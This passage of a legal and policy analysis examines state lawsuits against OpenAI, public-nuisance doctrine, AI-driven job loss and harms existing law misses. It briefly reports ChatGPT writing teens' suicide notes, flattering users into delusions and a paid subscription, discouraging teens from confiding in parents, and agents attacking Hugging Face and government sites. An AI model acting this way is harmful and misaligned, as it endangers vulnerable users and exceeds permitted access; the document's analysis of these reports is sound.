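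The Florida Attorney General bases the deception count on OpenAI's advertising. The company told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and Altman promoted one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state contrasts these claims with the findings of researchers who posed as teenagers and got drug plans and suicide notes from the chatbot. It also alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing on its GPT-4o model to one week so that it could launch a day before Google. The state has a stronger case on the claim about teenagers, since a judge may treat the one about experts as sales talk. OpenAI can point to ChatGPT's warning that it makes mistakes, much as it did in the *Walters* defamation case, but a parent who read that warning wouldn't learn that the chatbot might write a child's suicide note.

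The harms in the complaint range from mass shootings and suicides to embarrassment. One lawyer paid a $10,000 fine for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Allan Brooks spent weeks convinced that he had broken modern cryptography, and bought a subscription because ChatGPT told him he needed it to continue. Several of the worst examples, including Adam Raine's death and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, happened outside Florida. Florida can use them to help show what OpenAI knew, but it also has to show injury to Floridians.

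The Florida Attorney General also claims that ChatGPT is making its users worse at thinking. An individual would find it very hard to sue over this, because someone who reasons slightly less well has no obvious bodily injury and can't easily show lost income. The state relies heavily on an MIT Media Lab study that recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The state emphasizes that 83% of the ChatGPT users (15 of 18) couldn't recall a passage they had just written, but this mainly shows that people don't remember text a machine wrote for them. The state also cites research by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, but that research relied on 319 workers' descriptions of their own habits. Neither study measured a lasting loss of ability.

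If better research found a small decline across millions of people, the unfairness test could in principle cover it, as it covered Orkin's $34. Florida also invokes an older, looser definition from its courts, under which a practice can be unfair because it is unethical or oppressive. Florida lists cognitive decline among the risks it says OpenAI hid from consumers. Deception may be easier to prove than unfairness, because Florida would have to show that the risk was real and would have mattered to parents, but wouldn't have to find a child whose thinking had measurably declined.

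Florida seeks damages, court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled families as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion, and the state would receive it rather than the families. Prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading the Florida State University gunman's chat logs, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

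### The request to stop new models

OpenAI moved Florida's civil suit to federal court, arguing that the case raised federal questions because it cited a federal law on children's privacy (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The judge found she had no jurisdiction and returned the case to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

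On September 28, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT. He also objects to the chatbot calling itself "I" and to the ways it prolongs conversations. He argues that OpenAI has already accepted the need for outside control, because its leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

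According to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), he cites the Hugging Face hack, attempts to break into US government websites, and a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of bad behavior by models. Most of the incidents investigated by then were not known to have caused real-world harm. OpenAI had recently paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause suggests that the concern is serious, but it also gives a judge less reason to intervene urgently.

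The request about minors follows directly from the complaint, but the one about new models fits consumer law badly. An unreleased model can't have misled a customer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't injure Floridians by giving them bad advice. Uthmeier could argue that OpenAI's safety promises will stay false until someone else checks its work, but a court could fix that by ordering the company to stop making them.

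### The eight-state suits and the FTC's inquiry

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. The states say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents.

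*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that the states are copying a strategy that worked against Meta. In 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children. A judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. Meta also agreed in August to settle with nearly every state for up to $18 billion.

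OpenAI will probably argue that the people who were harmed were in crisis long before they used ChatGPT. That is a good defense to a wrongful death claim, but not to a claim that the company misled parents. OpenAI will probably also argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, but the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising. Both arguments are stronger where a state claims that the answers themselves were unfair.

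Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. All the suits are at an early stage. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, but support for action is broader, with 42 states led by New York investigating the company.

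In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test chatbots' effects on children and how they profit from keeping users engaged. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such a study can lead to a suit but usually produces a report, which may take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024.

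### Suing on behalf of a whole population

A state can sometimes sue on behalf of its residents without relying on a consumer statute. The doctrine of *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country", allows it to sue over harm to the health or economic well-being of its population. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), Georgia won a Supreme Court ruling against nearby Tennessee smelters whose fumes were killing its forests and crops, although the state owned little of the damaged land.

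A government can sue even when few people are directly affected. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), Puerto Rico accused American apple growers of illegally turning away its workers in favor of foreign ones. The case involved fewer than 800 temporary jobs, but the Supreme Court let it proceed because discrimination against some Puerto Ricans affected the island's people as a whole.

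A state could plausibly say the same about thousands of jobs lost to AI. But the apple growers had allegedly broken federal employment rules, while replacing workers with software is generally lawful. The doctrine lets a state sue, but the state must still identify a law that the defendant broke.

A state can't always recover money for damage to its economy. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that Hawaii couldn't collect antitrust damages from oil companies for harm to its "general economy." The justices feared that the companies would pay twice, since individual buyers could sue for the same overcharges.

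### How courts divided over opioids

Public nuisance claims appeal to governments because they address harm to a community, and a court can order the defendant to pay for the cleanup. The classic examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. A private claimant usually has to show a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's, but a government doesn't.

Thousands of state and local governments sued companies that made, distributed or sold opioid painkillers for public nuisance. They argued that misleading marketing and careless sales had caused an epidemic of addiction, and that the companies should pay for treatment and prevention. With a public nuisance claim, they did not have to prove which company's pills had addicted which patient.

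In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for creating a public nuisance through its marketing of opioids. The state's supreme court reversed the order in 2021. It held that the case concerned a lawful product, that the company no longer controlled the product after selling it, and that no public right was involved. On this view, injuries from a drug are private even when thousands of people suffer them, unlike damage to a river that a whole town shares.

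Other courts have split on such claims. In 2022 a federal judge held Walgreens liable in San Francisco. He found that its pharmacies had filled large numbers of suspicious prescriptions without checking them, and that this had contributed to a crisis in the city's public spaces and hospitals. Another federal judge took Oklahoma's view that year in a West Virginia case, but an appeals court overturned his decision in 2025. In December 2024 Ohio's supreme court ruled that the legislature had abolished such claims over products, which undermined a $650 million award to two counties.

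Despite this disagreement, companies agreed to pay governments more than $50 billion in settlements. AI companies could face the same pressure to settle.

### Which public right an AI claim would protect

The Florida Attorney General claims that ChatGPT has violated "the right to public health, safety, and peace." The San Francisco judge might accept that, but the Oklahoma court would probably say that each suicide or addiction is a private tragedy, however many there are. The same goes for the loss of critical thinking, since a million people who each reason a little less well have not obviously lost anything they held in common.

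Florida would have a stronger argument if it could show harm to something people share. For example, it might show that chatbots had sent so many users into psychiatric crisis that emergency rooms turned away other patients, including people who had never used a chatbot. An AI agent that shut down a city's water system or emergency telephone line would be an even clearer case, because that would resemble blocking a road. A deepfake or a false medical answer seen by one person is much further from the traditional idea of a public nuisance.

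Besides identifying a public right, a state would have to show that the company interfered with it unreasonably and contributed substantially to the harm, which is difficult if people use several companies' chatbots. AI companies would have less success with Johnson & Johnson's argument about control. A drug maker can't change a pill after selling it, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can quickly change how it behaves.

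### Whether these suits bypass the legislature

Critics object that suits like Florida's let attorneys general and judges make policy that elected lawmakers should make. If Uthmeier wins everything he asks for, a judge in a Florida county of about 100,000 people could decide whether OpenAI may build a new model anywhere in the world. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri makes a version of this objection, calling for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", as Walker and Lotz report. Settlements can raise the same problem, because they may impose detailed rules that no legislature has debated and no appeals court will review.

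Supporters answer that legislatures wrote consumer laws broadly on purpose. Congress didn't try to list every unfair practice in 1914, because businesses would have invented new ones. EPIC, a privacy group that welcomed Florida's suit, argues that "No law has an AI exemption." Most state attorneys general are elected, and lawmakers who dislike the results of their suits can change the law. After cities sued gun makers for public nuisance, Congress in 2005 barred most suits against the companies over crimes committed with their guns.

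That reply is convincing where a state accuses OpenAI of lying to parents, since applying an old ban on deception to a new product is ordinary enforcement. It is much less convincing as a defense of orders against new or self-improving models, because a legislature that banned misleading advertising has not also decided who may develop more capable AI or what proof of safety developers must give first.

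## Jobs and income lost to AI

The states suing OpenAI say that it harmed people who use ChatGPT. A worker whose employer replaces her with ChatGPT may lose much more money than most of those users, but she generally has no claim against OpenAI. Some workers in her position have rights against their employers, and these are usually much stronger in China and Europe than in the United States.

### Why the developer owes the worker nothing

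Suppose a bank buys an AI system to replace its translators. The translators have no contract with the system's developer, and their lost wages are a pure economic loss, like the taekwondo school's lost income. Gómez and Ruiz (2002), in *The Plural -and Misleading- Notion of Economic Loss in Tort*, point out that under the usual American rule, even a man who loses wages because someone carelessly destroyed his workplace gets nothing. An Ohio court rejected such a claim against a gas company in 1946, but a Spanish court allowed a similar one in 1986.

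The translators have a weaker case than the man whose workplace was destroyed, because the developer wasn't careless. It made a product that works and sold it to a willing buyer. The translators might accuse it of interfering with their employment contracts, especially if it advertised its software as a replacement for staff. But most American employees work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them at any time for almost any reason. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), California's Supreme Court held that interfering with a contract that either side may end at will is a tort only if the defendant does something independently wrongful, such as lying or making threats, and selling software isn't wrongful in itself.

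### The argument that the loss is only a transfer

William Bishop's *Economic Loss in Tort* (1982) gives the best-known economic defense of this result. Bishop argued that a business's lost income is often not a loss to society, because someone else gains it. In 1997, for example, part of a Manhattan office building's wall collapsed, and a nearby delicatessen had to close for five weeks. New York's highest court rejected its claim for lost income. On Bishop's theory, most of its customers bought lunch elsewhere, so other shops gained much of what the delicatessen lost. If the building's owner had to pay for that loss too, it would have a reason to spend more on precautions than the harm to society justified.

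Bishop was writing about accidents, but the argument is stronger for competition, because customers also pay less. Suppose 100 translators earn $50,000 a year each, or $5 million in total. An AI system then does all their work equally well for $100,000 a year, so their customers save $4.9 million a year. The result for society depends on what the translators do next.

| | All find other work at $30,000 | None finds work for a year |
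|---|---|---|
| Translators | lose $2 million | lose $5 million |
| Customers | gain $4.9 million | gain $4.9 million |
| Society | gains $2.9 million | loses $0.1 million |

If the translators find other work, society still gets all its translations, plus $3 million of additional work, and spends only $100,000 on the AI. If they find none, society has spent $100,000 to get the same translations as before, while 100 capable people sit idle.

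The argument therefore assumes that displaced workers soon do something else useful. *Core of Pure Economic Loss* (Dari-Mattiacci and Schäfer, 2005) objects to the standard theory partly because an event that costs people their income often also leaves valuable resources unused. In this example, however, the AI is so cheap that only four of the 100 translators would have to find jobs at $30,000 for society to gain overall. If the AI cost $2 million, 67 would have to find such jobs.

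The figures also leave out the extra translations customers would probably order at the lower price, which would increase the gain. They leave out long-term losses too, because losing a job can reduce a person's income for decades. The economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found in 2011 that American men who lost a steady job in a mass layoff missed out, over the long run, on an average of 1.4 years of their earlier earnings when unemployment was low, and 2.8 years when it was high. For someone who had earned $50,000 a year, that is $70,000 or $140,000.

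### Winners who don't have to pay

A more basic objection is that a gain to society doesn't help the people who lose. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. The change passes this test when the translators find other work, since the customers could pay them $2 million and keep $2.9 million. But the test doesn't require the customers to pay. If there are 10,000 customers, each saves $490 a year while each translator loses $20,000. The developer may also keep much of the gain. If it charged $3 million for a system that cost $100,000 to run, it would make $2.9 million and the customers would save only $2 million.

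The system could stay on the market even if its developer had to compensate the translators. If the developer had to pay them the $2 million they actually lost, it could sell its translations for $2.1 million, less than half the old price. If it had to pay their full former salaries, it would need to charge $5.1 million, so customers would stay with the translators and society would forgo the $2.9 million.

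So economics alone doesn't show that the translators should get nothing. The case against letting them sue depends more on the freedom to compete and on practical problems. A court would have to work out what each translator would have earned without AI, what she could earn now, and which of several AI companies took her work. A legislature that wants those who gain from AI to pay could use a tax or wage insurance instead.

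### What has happened to employment so far

The best-known evidence on displacement is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). It uses records from ADP, which handles the pay of about one in six American workers. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do and follows employment in each group from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

The August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, finds no widespread job loss across the economy, but a growing employment gap among the youngest workers. In the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% by June 2026, while in other occupations it had grown by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89/110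 ≈ 0.81), up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and base pay has changed little.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these patterns but do not claim to have shown that AI caused them. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening well after interest rates had peaked. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

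Other studies also find changes in early-career employment. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum used résumés and job advertisements to compare American firms that had adopted generative AI with those that had not. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports their finding that from 2023 the adopters cut their hiring of early-career workers by 22%. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since extended to 2026, uses a government survey of households and groups occupations by how much their exposure grew as AI improved. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of workers under 30 rose by about 3% in the least exposed quarter of occupations and fell by about 9% in the most exposed quarter, where the number of those without a bachelor's degree fell by about 15%.

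Several studies find that AI has had little or no effect on jobs or pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to government records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the estimates rule out average changes of more than about 2%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a US study that also found no clear relationship between AI and total employment. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the risk of unemployment in exposed American occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

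These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Danish study looked mainly at people who already had jobs, and a company that stops hiring beginners doesn't reduce their pay. The early start of the trend is a more serious problem, because it suggests something other than AI caused part of the 19% gap. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but nobody yet knows by how much. Studies that end in 2024 also provide little evidence about the far more capable systems that companies use now.

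The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study of an online labor platform where, within four months of ChatGPT's release, freelance writers' jobs had fallen by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

Employers increasingly blame AI for job cuts. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that they cited it for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. That was 21% of the cuts counted by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements. But these announcements cover a small part of all layoffs, since American employers dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. A company may also cite AI because it would rather tell investors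 that it is adopting AI than that its sales are weak.

### Chinese rulings against employers

Chinese courts have repeatedly ruled for workers replaced by AI, always against the employer rather than the AI's developer. Employment in China is not at will. An employer can end a contract if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes it impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms, but it must pay severance. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully generally owes double the normal severance.

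A man in Beijing had collected map data by hand for the same company since 2009. In 2024 the company switched to AI, abolished his department and dismissed him, citing changed circumstances. An arbitration panel and two courts ruled for him, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). They held that the rule on changed circumstances covers events an employer can't foresee or control, but this company had chosen to adopt AI and so had to bear the cost itself.

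In Hangzhou, a supervisor named Zhou checked AI models' answers until his employer gave the job to AI. Pak reports in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) that the company offered him a lower position with a 40% pay cut and dismissed him when he refused. In April 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling that the dismissal was unlawful, and it found the pay cut unreasonable. The ruling has official status as a model for later cases, according to The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026).

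The sums awarded are modest. A graphic designer named Wei received about 41,000 yuan ($6,000) when a company in Guangzhou dismissed him, and the courts awarded him another 35,000 yuan, or about four months' pay. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) quotes the judge, Chen Shiyuan, as saying that employers can't shift "the risks associated with normal technological updates" onto employees.

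Chen left open the possibility that some such dismissals are legal. According to China National Radio's report on the case (2026), she said that replacement by AI might count as a change in circumstances if the employer could not have resisted, foreseen or reasonably controlled it. Wei's employer still needed designers and couldn't prove that it had offered him one of its new design jobs. Taylor Wessing notes that another article of the same law allows redundancies because of "major technological innovation". An employer can therefore replace staff with AI if it follows the required procedure and pays ordinary severance.

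Eli Friedman, who studies labor at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the Chinese state lacks the capacity or interest to enforce its labor laws rigorously. A worker may have to go through arbitration and two courts to get a few months' pay.

Courts elsewhere have also ruled for employees. A textile company in Moscow gave a purchasing manager's duties to AI, offered her shorter hours and less pay, and dismissed her when she refused. A court ordered the company to take her back, according to the OECD's *Russian Court Rules in Favor of Worker Replaced by AI* (2025).

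### Notice in the United States

American law usually entitles a worker replaced by AI to advance notice at most. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of certain mass layoffs and plant closings, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. An employer that gives no notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay, or about $8,000 for a translator earning $50,000 a year. The act requires no payment if the employer gives proper notice, and no federal law requires severance pay.

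New York and Connecticut now ask employers whether AI was involved in layoffs, and California will do so from 2027. Connecticut's requirement took effect in October 2026. New York's layoff form has had a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation" since March 2025. More than 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, filed notices over the following 11 months, and none of them ticked it, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). Some of those forms were probably incomplete, given how often employers publicly blame AI for layoffs.

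California's new law, SB 951, will require more detail. An employer that lays off workers mainly because of AI will have to state how many jobs are affected, which tasks the AI will do and what type of system it is. The law applies to layoffs of at least 50 people within 30 days at a site that has employed at least 75 (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026). The 100 translators would get this notice if they all worked for one company, but not if they worked for ten agencies with ten translators each.

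The first versions of the bill would have let displaced workers bid first for other jobs at the same company and restricted their dismissal during the notice period, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). Legislators removed both provisions. The final law leaves the notice period and penalties as they were, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The law's main benefit may be better data, which could help determine how many jobs AI is replacing.

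### Consultation in Europe

A 1998 EU directive requires companies planning large layoffs to consult workers' representatives about ways to avoid the layoffs, reduce their number or soften their effects. The threshold varies by country and company size, but it is often 20 dismissals within 90 days. The company must try to reach an agreement, but it can go ahead with the layoffs if the talks fail.

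Some countries give workers more power. In Germany, employees can elect a works council. If a company has more than 20 employees and plans a major reorganization, the council can usually insist on a plan to compensate those who lose out. An arbitration board sets the terms if the two sides can't agree. In France, a court in Nanterre ordered a company in February 2025 to suspend new AI tools because it had started using them before it finished consulting its works council. The order delayed the tools but didn't give the council a veto.

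Under these rules, an employer may have to explain a job loss, negotiate over it and partly pay for it, even if the employer's decision is lawful. The rules don't require AI developers to take part in any of this.

### Union contracts

A union can negotiate protection that American law doesn't provide. In 2023 the Culinary Union, which represents hotel workers in Las Vegas, won contracts that promise workers who lose their jobs to technology $2,000 in severance for each year of service. A cook with ten years' service would get $20,000 without having to show that anyone had acted wrongfully. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have a contract, ratified in 2025, barring port equipment that works without any human involvement. That protects their jobs directly but gives up the savings that full automation might bring.

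Unionized employers in the United States must generally negotiate with the union over at least the effects of replacing members' work with AI, such as severance. But only about 6% of the country's private-sector workers belong to a union, and a union contract can't save jobs at a company that loses its customers to a rival with cheaper AI.

### Workers whom these rules miss

Freelancers get almost none of this protection. A company that stops sending documents to a freelance translator has not dismissed her, so it owes her no notice, consultation or severance unless her contract provides for them. American freelancers who jointly refuse to work below a certain rate may break competition law, which treats them as separate businesses fixing a price. The European Commission said in 2022 that it would not apply EU competition law to many collective agreements by self-employed people who work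 alone. This lets them bargain together, but it doesn't help those whose customers no longer want their work.

Employees can also lose their jobs because of AI their employer never adopted. Chegg, which sued Google over its AI summaries, cut 45% of its staff in October 2025 and blamed AI and the loss of visitors from Google. Those workers lost their jobs because students had found a substitute for Chegg, not because software had taken over their tasks. California's new disclosure rule would not clearly cover such a layoff, because it refers to AI that replaces or automates jobs. If an employer in this position goes bankrupt, its workers may not even collect the severance it promised them.

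Reduced hiring seems to be the main way AI has affected jobs so far, but people who were never hired have no employer to claim against. If the whole 19% gap were due to AI, 19 of every 100 young people who would otherwise have had a job in the exposed occupations would not have one, and nobody could identify which 19. Federal law on age discrimination doesn't help them, because it protects only people aged 40 and over.

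An earlier draft of SB 951 would have required companies to report when they permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI. The report would have gone to officials, since a company can't notify people it never hired. The final law instead requires a state agency to study the subject by January 2028.

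## Harms that no existing doctrine covers

The young people who were never hired have no claim, but a court could at least estimate the wages they missed. Advanced AI may also cause harms that have no obvious price, have no particular victim, or affect people who are not yet alive. Courts rarely see such cases. Yu and Hutson classified 559 US federal court opinions in disputes involving AI in *Visible to the Court* (2026). They considered a category for workers displaced by AI but found too few cases to need one. They concluded that results in federal court depend less on where AI has caused harm than on which harms existing statutes recognize.

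The first two requirements for a successful claim are a kind of loss the law recognizes and a claimant entitled to sue. Each of the five harms below fails one of them, so a court would dismiss the claim before asking who caused the harm or whether anyone did wrong.

### Less reliable shared information

People get much of what they know from shared sources such as forums, encyclopedias and news sites. Generative AI can damage these sources by making plausible but false text easy to produce, and by drawing away the people who used to add true text. Programmers used to post questions on public forums, where the answers stayed for others to find, but now they can ask a chatbot in private. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar forums that ChatGPT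 affected less.

In 2025, 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news and found a significant problem in 45% of them. This doesn't show that the public knows less than before, since newspapers make mistakes too, and a programmer may get a good answer faster from a chatbot. But a loss of public knowledge is plausible, especially since new models are trained partly on text that older ones generated.

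A reader who falls ill after following false medical advice has a claim like Ana's, but one who only has to spend longer working out what is true has no claim. That harm fails the first test because nobody has a legal interest in the general reliability of information.

### Loss of skill without a medical injury

Skills fade when people stop practicing them. Doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopy patients before the clinics introduced AI to help spot them. Afterwards, the doctors found growths in only 22% of patients when they worked without the AI, according to a 2025 study. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students, those who practiced math with a chatbot like ChatGPT later scored 17% lower on an exam without it than those who had practiced alone. A version that gave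 hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

A person who has lost a skill also depends on whoever sells the substitute. If an accountant can no longer prepare a tax return without her software and its price rises from $20 to $200 a month, she may have to pay the extra $2,160 a year.

A patient whose doctor carelessly misses a cancer can sue because she has a bodily injury, but the doctor can't sue the AI company for making her worse at her job. Li, discussing drafts of the EU's liability rules in *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI*, thinks a loss of autonomy by itself is unlikely to count as damage, so this kind of harm probably fails the first test too.

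### Declining economic and political influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI system suddenly seizing power. Companies and governments pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of what people now do, companies and governments will need them less. The paper compares this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. The loss could be relative, with people controlling a smaller share of a richer economy, or absolute, with people struggling to meet their basic needs.

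The US government got about 84% of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes in 2024. If AI replaced most paid work, the government would have to tax the owners of AI instead, and a few large companies might matter more to its budget than 160 million workers.

This is a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that such forecasts leave out collective action and social conflict. Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it, as though people would see their influence shrinking and do nothing. The ban on fully automated port equipment that dockworkers negotiated supports Jedlička's point. But the dockworkers could bargain because the ports still needed them, and AI might end that need.

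The law protects a person's right to vote but not the attention voters get from politicians. It also generally does not protect a worker's bargaining power unless employers collude to reduce it. The loss of influence therefore fails the first test as well.

### Exposure to a catastrophe that has not happened

A dangerous model puts people at risk from the day of its release, even if nobody ever misuses it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

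Suppose a model adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an outbreak that would kill 10 million Americans. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use to assess regulations, the risk costs the public $1 billion a year, or about $3 per person. In most years there is no outbreak, and nobody can claim the $3. If the outbreak comes, the victims have a recognized injury, but no company could pay for it.

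Tort law rarely compensates people for risk alone, even when the risk is much larger. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), a railroad had exposed a pipefitter to asbestos for about an hour a day over three years. His experts put his added risk of dying of cancer at 1% to 5%. The Supreme Court held that he couldn't recover damages for his fear of cancer while he had no symptoms. Some states make companies pay for medical checks after exposing people to a poison, but no medical check can detect exposure to a risky AI model. A claim for damages for this harm therefore fails the first test. A plaintiff who instead asks a court to stop the model avoids that problem but, in federal court, must show standing.

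### Harm to people not yet born

AI could harm future people by causing a catastrophe, or by helping a small group entrench its power for generations. The evidence for this harm is no stronger than the evidence for the catastrophe or loss of influence that would cause it.

A future person can suffer a kind of injury that the law already recognizes. In *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital* (1977), a hospital had given a 13-year-old girl the wrong type of blood, which years later injured the daughter she was carrying. The Illinois Supreme Court let the daughter sue, although she had not been conceived when the hospital made the mistake. New York's highest court rejected a similar claim in 1981.

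But the daughter had to be born before she could sue. Someone who will live in 2150 can't sue now, and living people generally can't sue on their behalf, so harm to that person fails the second test. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived will never be able to sue.

The philosopher Derek Parfit identified a further difficulty. A large change in society affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or so it may have produced an entirely different set of people. Those people can hardly complain that the change made them worse off, because without it they would not exist.

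### The harms compared across four bodies of law

The table includes job loss, which copyright and competition law cover only in part.

| Harm | First failed test | Tort | Copyright | Competition | Consumer protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable shared information | Recognized loss | Only if a false statement injures or defames someone | Only if someone copies protected work | Only if illegal conduct reduces competition | Only if a company misleads consumers or injures them unfairly |
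| Loss of skill | Recognized loss | No | No | Only overcharges caused by illegal conduct | Possibly, if the loss is substantial or the company hid it |
| Loss of influence | Recognized loss | No | No | Only where firms collude or gain market power illegally | No |
| Exposure to catastrophe | Recognized loss | Rarely, before an injury | No | No | Possibly, if the risk is significant or the company lied about it |
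| Harm to people not yet born | Claimant entitled to sue | In some states, for a bodily injury, after birth | No | No | No |
| Job loss | Recognized loss | No | Only for owners of copied work | Only if illegal conduct reduces competition | No |

Consumer-protection law has the best chance of reaching loss of skill, but Florida's claim about critical thinking is still untested.

### What other laws catch

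Privacy law protects people whose data a company collects or uses. Illinois, for example, lets people sue a company that scans their faces without consent. If a campaign used AI to manipulate voters, privacy law might help the voters whose personal data the campaign exploited, but it wouldn't help the others, who are also affected by the election result.

Anti-discrimination law can recognize a harm that shows up only in statistics about a group. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's AI screening tool, which many employers use, is biased against people over 40. The same law could cover part of the loss of economic influence if AI shut out older workers or women more than others, but it wouldn't cover a loss of bargaining power that affected everyone equally.

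Securities law makes companies listed in the United States tell investors about important risks to their business. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 4 of 169 incidents involving disinformation, concentrated power or damage to shared information. In one of these incidents, changes to Google's search algorithms reportedly cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed no risk of that type before or after. The paper doesn't conclude that companies broke the law, since a harm that costs investors nothing may not need disclosing. If a company does mislead investors, the investors can sue over it, but the Turkish news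 sites and their readers can't.

Criminal law, election rules and telephone regulations can punish a particular deception, but they don't cover the wider damage if AI fakes lead voters to stop believing genuine recordings. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million. The League of Women Voters sued him, partly under a law on automated calls. A jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

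Criminal law also comes closest to covering exposure to risk, because it doesn't always require an injury. Driving drunk is a crime even if the driver gets home safely. Many states punish reckless endangerment, which means consciously creating a serious and unjustified danger to other people. A developer might be guilty of this if it released a model after its own tests showed that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. But a prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone knew of the danger and ignored it, which would be difficult if the company had added safeguards it thought would work.

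### Why individual claims miss societal harm

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. Suppose the police use a facial recognition system that often misidentifies Black people. A man they wrongly arrest suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of what he and the system's other victims suffer. But everyone, including people the cameras never scan, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Damage to that interest is societal harm, and even a class action can't compensate for it, because it isn't part of any victim's claim.

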